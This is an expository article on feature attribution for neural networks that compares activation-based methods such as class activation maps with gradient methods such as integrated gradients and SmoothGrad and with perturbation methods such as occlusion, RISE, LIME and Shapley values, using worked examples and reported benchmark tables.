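# Feature attribution from a neural network's recorded activations, compared with gradient and perturbation methods

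## What does a feature attribution claim, and what can be recorded from a network?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining one output of a neural network. It scores every part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, by how much it mattered to that output. A clinician may need these scores to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may need them to find the spurious cue behind a mistake. In the United States, lenders must state their principal reasons for rejecting an applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that picks those reasons by attribution score.

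Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture that their network classified as a pomeranian and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For most positions, the network still classified it as a pomeranian. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability dropped sharply, which showed that the face mattered to the classification. The network's answer then became "tennis ball", because there was also a ball in the picture.

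Text gives a harder case. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, gets sentences of this form right about 80% of the time. When the model answers "Mary", the "Mary" in the sentence obviously matters. The second "John" also matters a great deal, because replacing it with "Mary" would make "John" the right completion. But the two words matter in different ways, and it is not clear that one number per word can express the difference.

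### What a single run leaves behind

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using weights fixed by training, then usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the logit as the quantity to explain. This is a good choice because an answer's probability also changes when a rival answer's logit does.

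The derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes as the pixel changes. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the "dog" logit by 0.02, the derivative is about 2. One backward pass through the network, the same kind of computation used in training, gives the logit's derivatives with respect to all the pixels.

The clean run is the network's ordinary run on the unaltered input. Anyone with access to the network's internals can store the activations from this run, and which activations exist depends on the architecture.

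A convolutional network, the older standard design for images, slides small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. Later layers apply filters to the maps of earlier ones, so their patterns become more complex and their grids usually coarser. Each layer has many maps, also called channels. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) reports 512 channels in the last feature block of the image classifier VGG16 and 2,048 in that of ResNet50.

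Many of these networks end in a very simple way. A pooling step collapses each final map to a single number, its average over all positions, and a linear layer multiplies those numbers by class-specific weights and adds them up. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write the logit for class $c$, leaving out a constant, as

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y),$$

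where $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of map $k$ at position $(x,y)$ and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that map for the class. Everything on the right is either a weight or a number that one forward run produces, and the positions still correspond roughly to places in the photograph. Networks without this ending are less convenient. The one that Zeiler and Fergus used flattens 256 final maps of 6 by 6 into a list of 9,216 numbers and sends the list through further layers, in which the terms no longer simply add up.

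A transformer, the architecture of GPT-2 and of most current language models, handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The sentence about John and Mary has 14. Each token starts out as a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer adds something to that vector. This running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on networks' internal mechanisms, layer $\ell$ performs two additions:

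$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention term moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes attention weights that sum to one over that position and, in a model like GPT-2, the earlier ones. It also computes a value vector for every position, which holds the content available for copying. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term works on each position separately and applies a nonlinear function between two matrix multiplications.

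The equations leave out normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size before it enters a block. After the last layer, the model normalises again, and a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so one run on the example sentence yields 144 tables of attention weights, along with the value vectors, the MLP activations, the residual stream at every layer and the normalisation factors. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can also store what each block added to it. By the middle layers, the vector at the position of "Mary" also contains information from earlier tokens, so a large attention weight on that position cannot simply be read as a weight on the word itself. The attention weights and normalisation factors also depend on the input, but some methods treat their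 recorded values as constants. This is called freezing, and it makes the remaining arithmetic much simpler.

### Recorded values, derivatives and reruns

Attribution methods are easiest to sort by the evidence they use. Activation-based methods build their scores mainly from values recorded during a run on the unaltered input. Gradient methods use derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Perturbation methods change or remove features, run the network again and measure how the output changes, as Zeiler and Fergus did by covering parts of an image with a grey square.

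The methods therefore need different amounts of computation. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* from Captum, a widely used software library for attribution, lists one forward and one backward pass per input for the plain gradient, and one forward pass per feature for the simplest removal method. If each token is a feature, the removal method needs 14 forward passes for the sentence about John and Mary. A method that tries every combination of present and absent tokens needs $2^{14}$, or 16,384.

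An attribution has to connect a recorded activation to the output, in practice often through a weight from a later layer or a derivative. The strength of an activation alone doesn't show how much it affects the output. In another of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to faces, but the probability of the correct class depended on the dog. The network used many maps, and the most active one did not determine that probability.

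Many methods are mixtures for this reason. Grad-CAM, a popular method for images, averages the derivatives of the output over each feature map and multiplies the map's activations by that average. Captum lists it under gradient methods, as do Sarpong and Commey. Zhang and McMillan put class activation maps, the family it descends from, in a separate group of "representation" methods. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups methods into perturbation, gradient and linear approximation, with no group for recorded activations. Linear approximation methods fit a simple linear model to the network's behaviour. When the data for the fit come from rerunning the network on altered inputs, these count as perturbation methods if we sort by evidence.

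### Baselines, completeness and the deletion test

To say how much a feature contributed, one needs some idea of its absence, and a pixel cannot simply be absent. The baseline is the reference input, or value, that stands in for absence. Common choices are zero, the average over the data, a sample from the training set, or a blurred copy of the image. A method has the property of completeness if its scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output:

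$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

with $\phi_i$ the score of feature $i$, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline. Some methods have no explicit baseline and make the scores sum to $f(x)$ itself.

A feature's attribution can depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey consider the function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. Two standard methods give each feature one half when the baseline is $(0,0)$. When the baseline is $(1,0)$, only the second feature has changed, so it gets 1 and the first gets 0. Both results satisfy completeness, but they explain changes from different starting points.

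The usual tests of attribution scores remove or restore features in order of score. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the versions for images, called deletion and insertion. The deletion test removes pixels from the highest score downwards and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts with all the original pixels removed and restores them in the same order, so a larger area is better. *RISE* replaces deleted pixels with a constant colour but starts insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because on a plain canvas the outline of the inserted region can itself affect the prediction. For example, an oval patch may be classified as "balloon".

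Take an invented case with four features. The predicted class has probability 0.1 when all are absent. Features A and B carry the same evidence, so that having either or both adds 0.6; C adds 0.2; D adds nothing. With everything present the probability is 0.9. Two attribution methods rank the features differently:

| Features removed or restored | Deletion, order A, B, C, D | Deletion, order A, C, B, D | Insertion, order A, B, C, D | Insertion, order A, C, B, D |
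|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Area under the curve | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The areas come from joining the points with straight lines. The order that puts A and B together scores better on deletion, because the probability falls only once both are gone. The order that brings in C early scores better on insertion, because B adds nothing once A is present.

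The text versions work on a selected set of words, which researchers call a rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung et al., 2019), a benchmark for such explanations, defines comprehensiveness as the drop in the predicted class's probability when one removes the rationale, and sufficiency as the drop when one keeps only the rationale. Higher comprehensiveness is better. Lower sufficiency is better, despite its name, because a small drop means that the selected words were enough. If a method scores words instead of selecting them, one uses the top-scoring words as the rationale, and *ERASER* also averages over cut-offs at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. In the invented case, choosing A and B gives a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.2. Choosing A and C gives 0.2 and 0, which is worse on comprehensiveness but better on sufficiency.

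### Three things a score may mean

Shanklin and colleagues think such conflicts are to be expected because the same list of scores can be read as a forecast of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a way of selecting a few features. Each reading needs its own test. That seems right, but for comparing methods it is more helpful to separate three claims about what a feature did.

The weakest claim a feature attribution can make is that the output is sensitive to the feature, meaning that changing the feature changes the output. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon et al., 2017) describes derivatives as showing what would make an image more or less a car, which is different from what makes it a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) includes a picture of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. A map of derivatives marks the flowers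 because changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the rooster, even though the flowers are not evidence for a rooster.

A stronger claim is that the feature supplied a share of the output. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) divides the whole output among the pixels, so that each score measures how much a pixel supports the presence of, say, a scooter. A feature's share can differ from the output's sensitivity to it. In the four-feature case, removing A alone changes nothing. But if one adds the features in every possible order and averages the change in output when A is added, A gets 0.3. B also gets 0.3, C gets 0.2 and D gets 0, and these sum to 0.8, the full difference from the baseline. *Null importance* (2026) draws the same distinction more generally, showing that a feature can add nothing when all the others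 are present and still contribute to smaller sets.

The third claim is that the network used the feature in a particular internal step. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explain how GPT-2 small handles sentences like the one about John and Mary, using 26 attention heads in seven groups. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) summarises their proposal as finding the two names, detecting which one repeats and predicting the other. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 produce most of the signal against the repeated name, mainly by steering later attention away from its first position. On this account, "Mary" supplies the name that the model outputs, and the second "John" supplies the information about which name to avoid. An attribution method could correctly give both words high scores without showing these different roles. Barez and colleagues make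 the general point that input attribution indicates which features matter but not necessarily how the model processes them.

A method can therefore be judged by two standards, which Zhang and McMillan distinguish. Output faithfulness is the degree to which highly scored features control the network's output. Internal faithfulness is the degree to which they do so through the same sequence of intermediate representations and feature detectors that supported the prediction on the unmodified input. A claim about sensitivity needs only output faithfulness, while a claim about an internal step needs internal faithfulness. Claims about each feature's share of the output don't fit neatly under either standard, because completeness fixes the total of the shares but not how to divide it.

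The literature often conflates the two standards. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that most authors define faithfulness either informally, as reflecting the model's actual reasoning, or through specific tests such as sufficiency. Its own stricter definition requires attribution scores to predict the effects of a stated family of changes to within a set tolerance. It also requires that training has prepared the model for changes of that kind, which rules out off-distribution inputs (altered inputs unlike anything the model was trained on). This is still a standard for outputs, as are all eight tests that Shanklin and colleagues rewrite in a common notation, because each test uses only the network's output scores on the original and altered inputs.

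In the four-feature case, such tests can't distinguish between two networks that use A and B in a different order. Suppose one network reads A first and reads B only if A is missing, while the other reads B first and reads A only if B is missing. Both give the same output for all 16 combinations of features, so every deletion curve is the same for both. But their activations in the clean run differ. The unit that reads B stays at zero in the first network, and the unit that reads A stays at zero in the second.

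## How do gradient and perturbation methods measure importance?

Gradient and perturbation methods both treat the network as a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into one number, usually a logit, and measure how that number changes when the input changes. In both families, most methods were developed to fix a problem with a simpler method, and the fix usually added a new choice for the user to make.

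### Four ways to use a gradient

The simplest score is the plain gradient, also known as saliency:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

For a small change $\delta$ to the input, $f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \phi_i \delta_i$. The scores $\phi_i$ are therefore the coefficients of the linear function that approximates the network near $x$, and Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* explains the method this way.

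Many users drop the gradient's sign. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, explain why with the example of a ball. Brightening the ball's pixels should lower the "ball" score if the ball is dark on a bright background and raise it if the ball is white on a dark one, so the sign depends on the lighting rather than on whether the pixels matter. They got clearer maps from absolute values for ordinary photographs, but the sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in their data.

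For text, the gradient for a token is a vector, with one derivative for each number in the token's embedding (its starting vector). A common way to turn this vector into a single score is to take its length. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Jacobian Scopes* that this length multiplied by a small number $\varepsilon$ is, to first order, the largest change in the logit that any change of size $\varepsilon$ to the token's embedding can cause.

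One of the plain gradient's two well-known faults is saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

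The other fault is noise. Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled, with high scores on scattered pixels that seem unrelated to the object. Smilkov and colleagues made several changes to one image, each too small for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed sharply from one version to the next. They reason that nothing in ordinary training makes derivatives vary smoothly, so much of the speckle may be meaningless local variation. They also acknowledge that the scattered pixels may really be central to the decision, in which case the map is accurate.

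**Gradient times input** addresses a more basic limitation. A derivative contains no information about how much of the feature is present. Multiplying the two gives

$$\phi_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

In a linear model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient times the input is $w_i x_i$, which is what feature $i$ adds to the total. In most networks the scores don't add up to the output. Saturation also remains a problem, because a zero gradient gives a zero score whatever the input. If zero encodes black, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball correctly. Smilkov and colleagues add that a sharp edge in the photograph can show up in the map even when the gradients contain no edge, so a map can look more convincing simply because it resembles the picture.

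**SmoothGrad**, their own method, is a repair for the noise. It adds random noise to the image many times, computes the gradient each time, and averages:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

A noise level of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well for their network, and the maps changed little after about 50 samples. In 200 randomly chosen images, they judged the results more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. They judged by eye because nobody knew the correct map for any of the images. The comparison shows that averaging removes speckle, but not whether the speckle was an error.

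According to Sarpong and Commey, the average estimates the gradient of a different function, $\tilde f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\epsilon)]$, which is the network's output blurred over a neighbourhood of size $\sigma$. SmoothGrad is therefore exact for this smoothed network but approximate for the real one. Some versions average absolute values instead, and their result isn't the gradient of any smoothed network. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise to samples whose pixel values fall outside the valid range. Almost every SmoothGrad map in its experiment contained such noise, in proportions of up to 12.62%.

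**Integrated gradients** is a repair for saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues choose a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from the baseline to the input, collecting gradients along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

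The same thing happens with any number of features. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))$ be the output at a point on the path. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$ on the left and the sum of the scores on the right. Since $g(1) = f(x)$ and $g(0) = f(x')$,

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

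This property is called completeness. It holds for ReLU networks despite their kinks, as long as the path meets the kinks only at isolated points. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral. If the baseline is zero and the only point is the input itself, the sum reduces to gradient times input.

### The choice of path

Completeness holds for any smooth path from the baseline to the input because the total depends only on the two ends, but the path affects how that total is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line because it treats symmetric features alike. Two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Among single-path methods, only the straight line guarantees this.

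Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, point out that the straight line from baseline to image adds fine texture at the same rate as the object's outline, and that fine texture can trigger erratic gradients. They use a standard matrix decomposition to break the difference between image and baseline into components, and add the largest first. An earlier alternative, Guided Integrated Gradients, changes the features with the smallest gradients at each step. Other methods keep the path among images that a generative model can produce, which requires training that model as well.

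Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better scores than other path methods. They caution that their path is optimal only in how well it reconstructs the image at each stage, which doesn't make the attribution faithful. They note that the usual axioms don't guarantee faithfulness for the straight line either. The user therefore has to choose a path, and two users who choose different paths can credit different pixels even though both attributions satisfy completeness.

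### Removing features and running the network again

Perturbation methods need no derivatives, so they also work on a model that one can query but not open. Occlusion, the method behind the grey square and the pomeranian, replaces a patch $p$ of the input with a reference value and takes the difference:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced}).$$

When patches overlap, Captum scores each pixel by averaging the differences for all patches that contain it. The result is easy to interpret, but it describes only the effect of removing one patch or feature from an otherwise complete input. A and B would therefore both score zero in the invented four-feature case.

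RISE avoids this by removing many parts at once, at random. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the procedure. One starts with a coarse grid, switches each cell on or off independently, enlarges the grid to the size of the image, and shifts it by a random amount. Multiplying the image by the mask $M$ darkens the cells that are off. After many such runs, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M)\, M_i\big]}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]},$$

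where $\odot$ is multiplication pixel by pixel. If the mask values were all exactly 0 or 1, this would be the average output over the runs in which pixel $i$ was visible. A now gets credit from the runs in which B happens to be dark.

Under this formula, an irrelevant pixel scores about the average output over all masks rather than zero, so only the differences between pixels carry information. Whole cells switch on and off together, so a pixel beside an important one also gets a high score, which makes the maps smooth. Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE did better than existing methods on their deletion and insertion tests, and about as well on a test of whether the map points to the object that people had marked. The first result is less surprising given that RISE computes its scores from masked images and the deletion and insertion tests also mask images.

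LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses the reruns to fit a simple model. Let $z$ be a list of zeros and ones that records which features are present, and $x_z$ the corresponding altered input. LIME looks for a linear function $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for altered inputs that resemble the original, and the penalty $\Omega$ favours functions with few nonzero coefficients. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the scores. They are useful to the extent that a linear function fits, and they depend on how quickly the weights fall off as the altered inputs become less similar to the original. The user chooses this rate, usually without any evidence about which neighbourhood is right.

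### Shapley values

Shapley values take the idea of varying the context to its limit. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features, and $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $N$ the set of all $d$ features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

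The bracketed term is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to the set $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all $d$ features. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, out of $d!$ orderings. The score is therefore the feature's average effect over all orderings, which is the calculation that gave A and B 0.3 each.

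Shapley showed that no other rule meets four conditions together. The scores must satisfy completeness, interchangeable features must get equal scores, a feature that never changes anything must get zero, and the scores for the sum of two games must equal the sum of the scores for each game. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee unified several attribution methods under this scheme and named it SHAP. But the four conditions apply only once $v$ is fixed, and they don't determine what it means for a feature to be absent.

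An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every subset, because every subset has a nonzero weight in the formula and, for a general network, the output for one subset can't be calculated from the others. Each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, which gives more than a million subsets. Grouping pixels into regions or letters into words reduces the number of subsets, but gives only one score per group.

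For larger inputs, one estimates the scores by sampling. The simplest way is to draw a random order of the features, add them to the baseline one by one in that order, and record how much each changes the output. One repeats this for $M$ orders and averages the changes for each feature. The changes within a single order already add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so even a very rough estimate satisfies completeness, and satisfying it doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate. The estimate is unbiased and its variance falls in proportion to $1/M$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

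KernelSHAP, the other common approach, fits the same kind of linear function as LIME but without the penalty, and with the weights

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features present. These weights are largest for inputs with almost everything present or almost everything absent. They are infinite for the full and empty inputs, which one handles by forcing the linear function to match the network exactly at both. If the fit covers all subsets, the coefficients are the Shapley values. With a sample of subsets they are an estimate.

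Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness but can disagree even about a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight path. Shapley values give each feature one half, because the output changes only when the second feature is moved from its baseline, and either feature can be second. They conclude that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective, which seems right, since integrated gradients identifies the value that limits the output and Shapley values reflect that neither feature changes the output alone.

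### What stands for an absent feature

Gradient and perturbation methods that compare an input with a baseline give no importance to features that match the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black ball on a white background gets none. Integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero for a black pixel. Occlusion with a black patch leaves the ball unchanged, so it records no change in the output. Shapley values are also zero for the ball's pixels, because adding a black pixel to a black image changes nothing. With a white baseline, the ball could receive importance, but the white background would get none.

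Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero, and they regard a black image as natural for object recognition. With such a baseline, the scores add up to roughly the network's output for the input being explained, but this doesn't show that black stands for missing information. The training data may not have included a black image, or the uniform grey that is the average image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

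Averaging over several baselines makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary baseline. Expected gradients draws baselines from the training data and averages the integrated gradients from each. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws them from the straight line between an initial baseline and the input. The gradient at any point on the line counts only for baselines that lie before it, so the average equals a single integral with weights that never decrease towards the input. The scores add up to the output minus the average output over the sampled baselines, rather than to $f(x) - f(x')$. The user still has to choose the distribution from which the baselines are drawn.

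For text, the usual baseline replaces each token embedding with a zero vector. Integrated gradients then follows a path that scales all the embeddings from zero to their full values at the same rate. Halfway along, the vector for "Mary" is half its full embedding, which isn't the embedding of any word.

Liu and colleagues examined this path in LLaMA-3.2, a family of language models from Meta. In one example, the model predicted that a person is liberal, and the gradient at the real input pointed to the word "Columbia". Integrated gradients gave far more weight to the earliest tokens, which obscured that word. To find out why, they plotted the gradients at successive points on the path. About 1% of the way from the baseline, the gradients were large, concentrated on the first few positions, and fell off roughly exponentially after that. Liu and colleagues explained this by attention sinks,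 the tendency of transformers to direct a lot of attention to the first tokens regardless of what those tokens are. The gradients there were so large that this stretch dominated the integral. Further along the path, words such as "and" often had the highest scores.

They conclude that integrated gradients performs poorly for language models because much of its path lies outside the training distribution. The plots explain one example, so the broader evidence has to come from their ablation test. They ranked the tokens in 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a collection of narrative passages whose last word readers can guess only from the wider context. They then replaced the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. They ran the test once with zero vectors as replacements and once with the model's padding token. A larger fall means a better ranking:

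| Model | Integrated gradients, zero vectors | Gradient times input, zero vectors | Integrated gradients, padding token | Gradient times input, padding token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
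| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

For the LLaMA models, integrated gradients does worse with either replacement, which fits the diagnosis. For the Qwen models, it does about as well as a method that needs only one gradient, despite using a path of 20 points. For Gemma-3 1B, a very large gap disappears when the replacement changes. On a translation task with zero vectors, integrated gradients was the best method for Gemma-3 4B, at 1.34 against 1.20 for the runner-up, but it lost that lead with the padding token. So the distortion is real in at least one family of models, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it affects all of them. The reversals also show that the test's results depend on the choice of baseline.

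*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses the embedding of a mask token as the baseline for integrated gradients. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore text in which the mask token replaces a random share of the tokens, so the mask token comes to mean that a position holds no information. Ordinary language models, which learn only to predict the next token, have no such baseline, because their training never taught them to read zero vectors or padding tokens as the absence of information.

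The argument is convincing for the baseline but less so for the path. The paper describes the path as made up of states on which the model trained, but that is true only of its two ends. Training included the mask token and real tokens, not the vectors between them. If only one token moves from the mask to its real embedding, these intermediate points don't affect its score, because completeness makes the score equal to the logit with the token present minus the logit with it masked. Two ordinary runs would give the same number without any integration. If all the tokens move together, how the total is divided among them depends on the intermediate points, and the off-distribution problem could return.

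### Fixed values and likely replacements

Perturbation methods create off-distribution inputs more obviously. Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's age and years of employment, and the applicant is 60 with 35 years of work. Removing age by setting it to 20 makes the model assess a person who started work 15 years before birth. The resulting change in output may reflect the model's behaviour on an impossible record more than the role of age in the original decision. Images with grey squares and sentences with zeroed tokens have the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues raise it against tests that alter the highest-scoring pixels, since the network's output score may drop because its training data contained no such pictures. They also suspect that it causes artefacts in Shapley values, which are computed from every possible combination of input and baseline features.

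There are two main ways to fill the gap. The first is to use a fixed value:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}),$$

where $x_S$ holds the features that are present and $x'_{\bar S}$ the baseline values of the rest. A common variant draws the missing values from the data and averages, but without regard to the features that remain, so it can still produce the impossible applicant. The second way is to draw replacements that are likely given what remains:

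$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

For an applicant with 35 years of employment, this would fill in ages of about 50 and over. The inputs stay realistic. When the features are statistically independent, this gives the same result as the variant that draws from the data.

Likely replacements have their own drawback when features are correlated, because they can give credit to a feature that the network ignores. Suppose a network computes $f = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data. We can then infer $x_1$ from $x_2$, so the expected output is the same whether we keep only the first feature or only the second. The Shapley values therefore divide the credit equally, and $x_2$ gets half, whereas with a fixed baseline it gets zero.

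Researchers disagree about which drawback is worse. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend replacing features without regard to the remaining ones in almost all cases, because conditioning on the remaining features confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on risk management, prefer replacements that are likely given the remaining features, because otherwise the model is evaluated on cases that never occur. Each position suits a different purpose. If a feature is a perfect copy of another but the network ignores it, crediting it is reasonable when one wants to know what information in an applicant's file predicts the decision, but plainly an error when one wants to know which inputs the network depends on.

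Likely replacements are also hard to produce because they require a second model, such as a model of how the features depend on one another or, for images, a generator that can plausibly fill in a missing region. That model's mistakes affect the scores, and the user can't easily distinguish their effects from the behavior of the network under study.

### Sensitivity, path averages and stated changes

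A plain gradient measures local sensitivity and needs no baseline. It predicts the effect of removing a feature only if the network is close to linear all the way from the original input to the input without that feature, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that nothing in ordinary training encourages this. SmoothGrad measures sensitivity averaged over a neighbourhood of the input.

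Integrated gradients scores each feature by averaging the output's sensitivity to it along a chosen path from a baseline to the input, then multiplying by how much the feature changes between the two. The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs on the input and the baseline, which one can check by running the network on both. Individual scores usually can't be checked this way, because when the input and baseline differ in more than one feature, there is generally no single change to the input whose effect equals one feature's score.

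An occlusion score has the most direct meaning because it measures the effect of a stated change to the input. Anyone can repeat the experiment if the replacement value is reported. RISE and Shapley values average over many such changes, and LIME fits a linear model to their effects, so their scores also describe the effects of specified changes. With all of these methods, the network may behave atypically on the altered inputs.

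None of these methods can distinguish between networks that give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues make this a formal requirement for gradient methods, called implementation invariance. They argue that scores shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent sets of weights training reached, and they fault DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through the layers, for violating the requirement. Perturbation methods satisfy it automatically because they use only outputs. The requirement is sensible for output faithfulness but a serious limitation for internal faithfulness, because the two networks that read A and B in a different order must get identical scores.

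## How do class activation maps turn recorded image features into heat maps?

Class activation mapping starts from the feature maps that a convolutional network produces when it processes the unaltered image. It gives each feature map a weight, adds the weighted maps together and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Because the heat map depends on these internal feature maps, two networks that give the same output for every input can get different heat maps, which can't happen with input gradients, occlusion or Shapley values. The difference is informative only if the weights reflect how the later layers use the feature maps. The methods in this family differ mainly in how they choose those weights.

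### An exact sum over positions

When a network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the logit adds up each channel's activations over all positions and then combines the channels. Zhou and colleagues reverse the order, combining the channels at each position first. With $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, this gives

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}, \qquad S_c = \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}.$$

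The grid of values $M^c$ is the class activation map, or CAM. Suppose the feature maps have only two positions, left and right. One channel has activations (3, 0) and weight 2, and another has activations (1, 2) and weight −1. The CAM is (5, −2), and its values add up to the logit, 3.

The sum is exact because only linear operations connect the last feature maps to the logit. Activations at an earlier layer pass through further filters and ReLUs, so the effect of one activation depends on the others, and no fixed set of weights gives the logit for every image.

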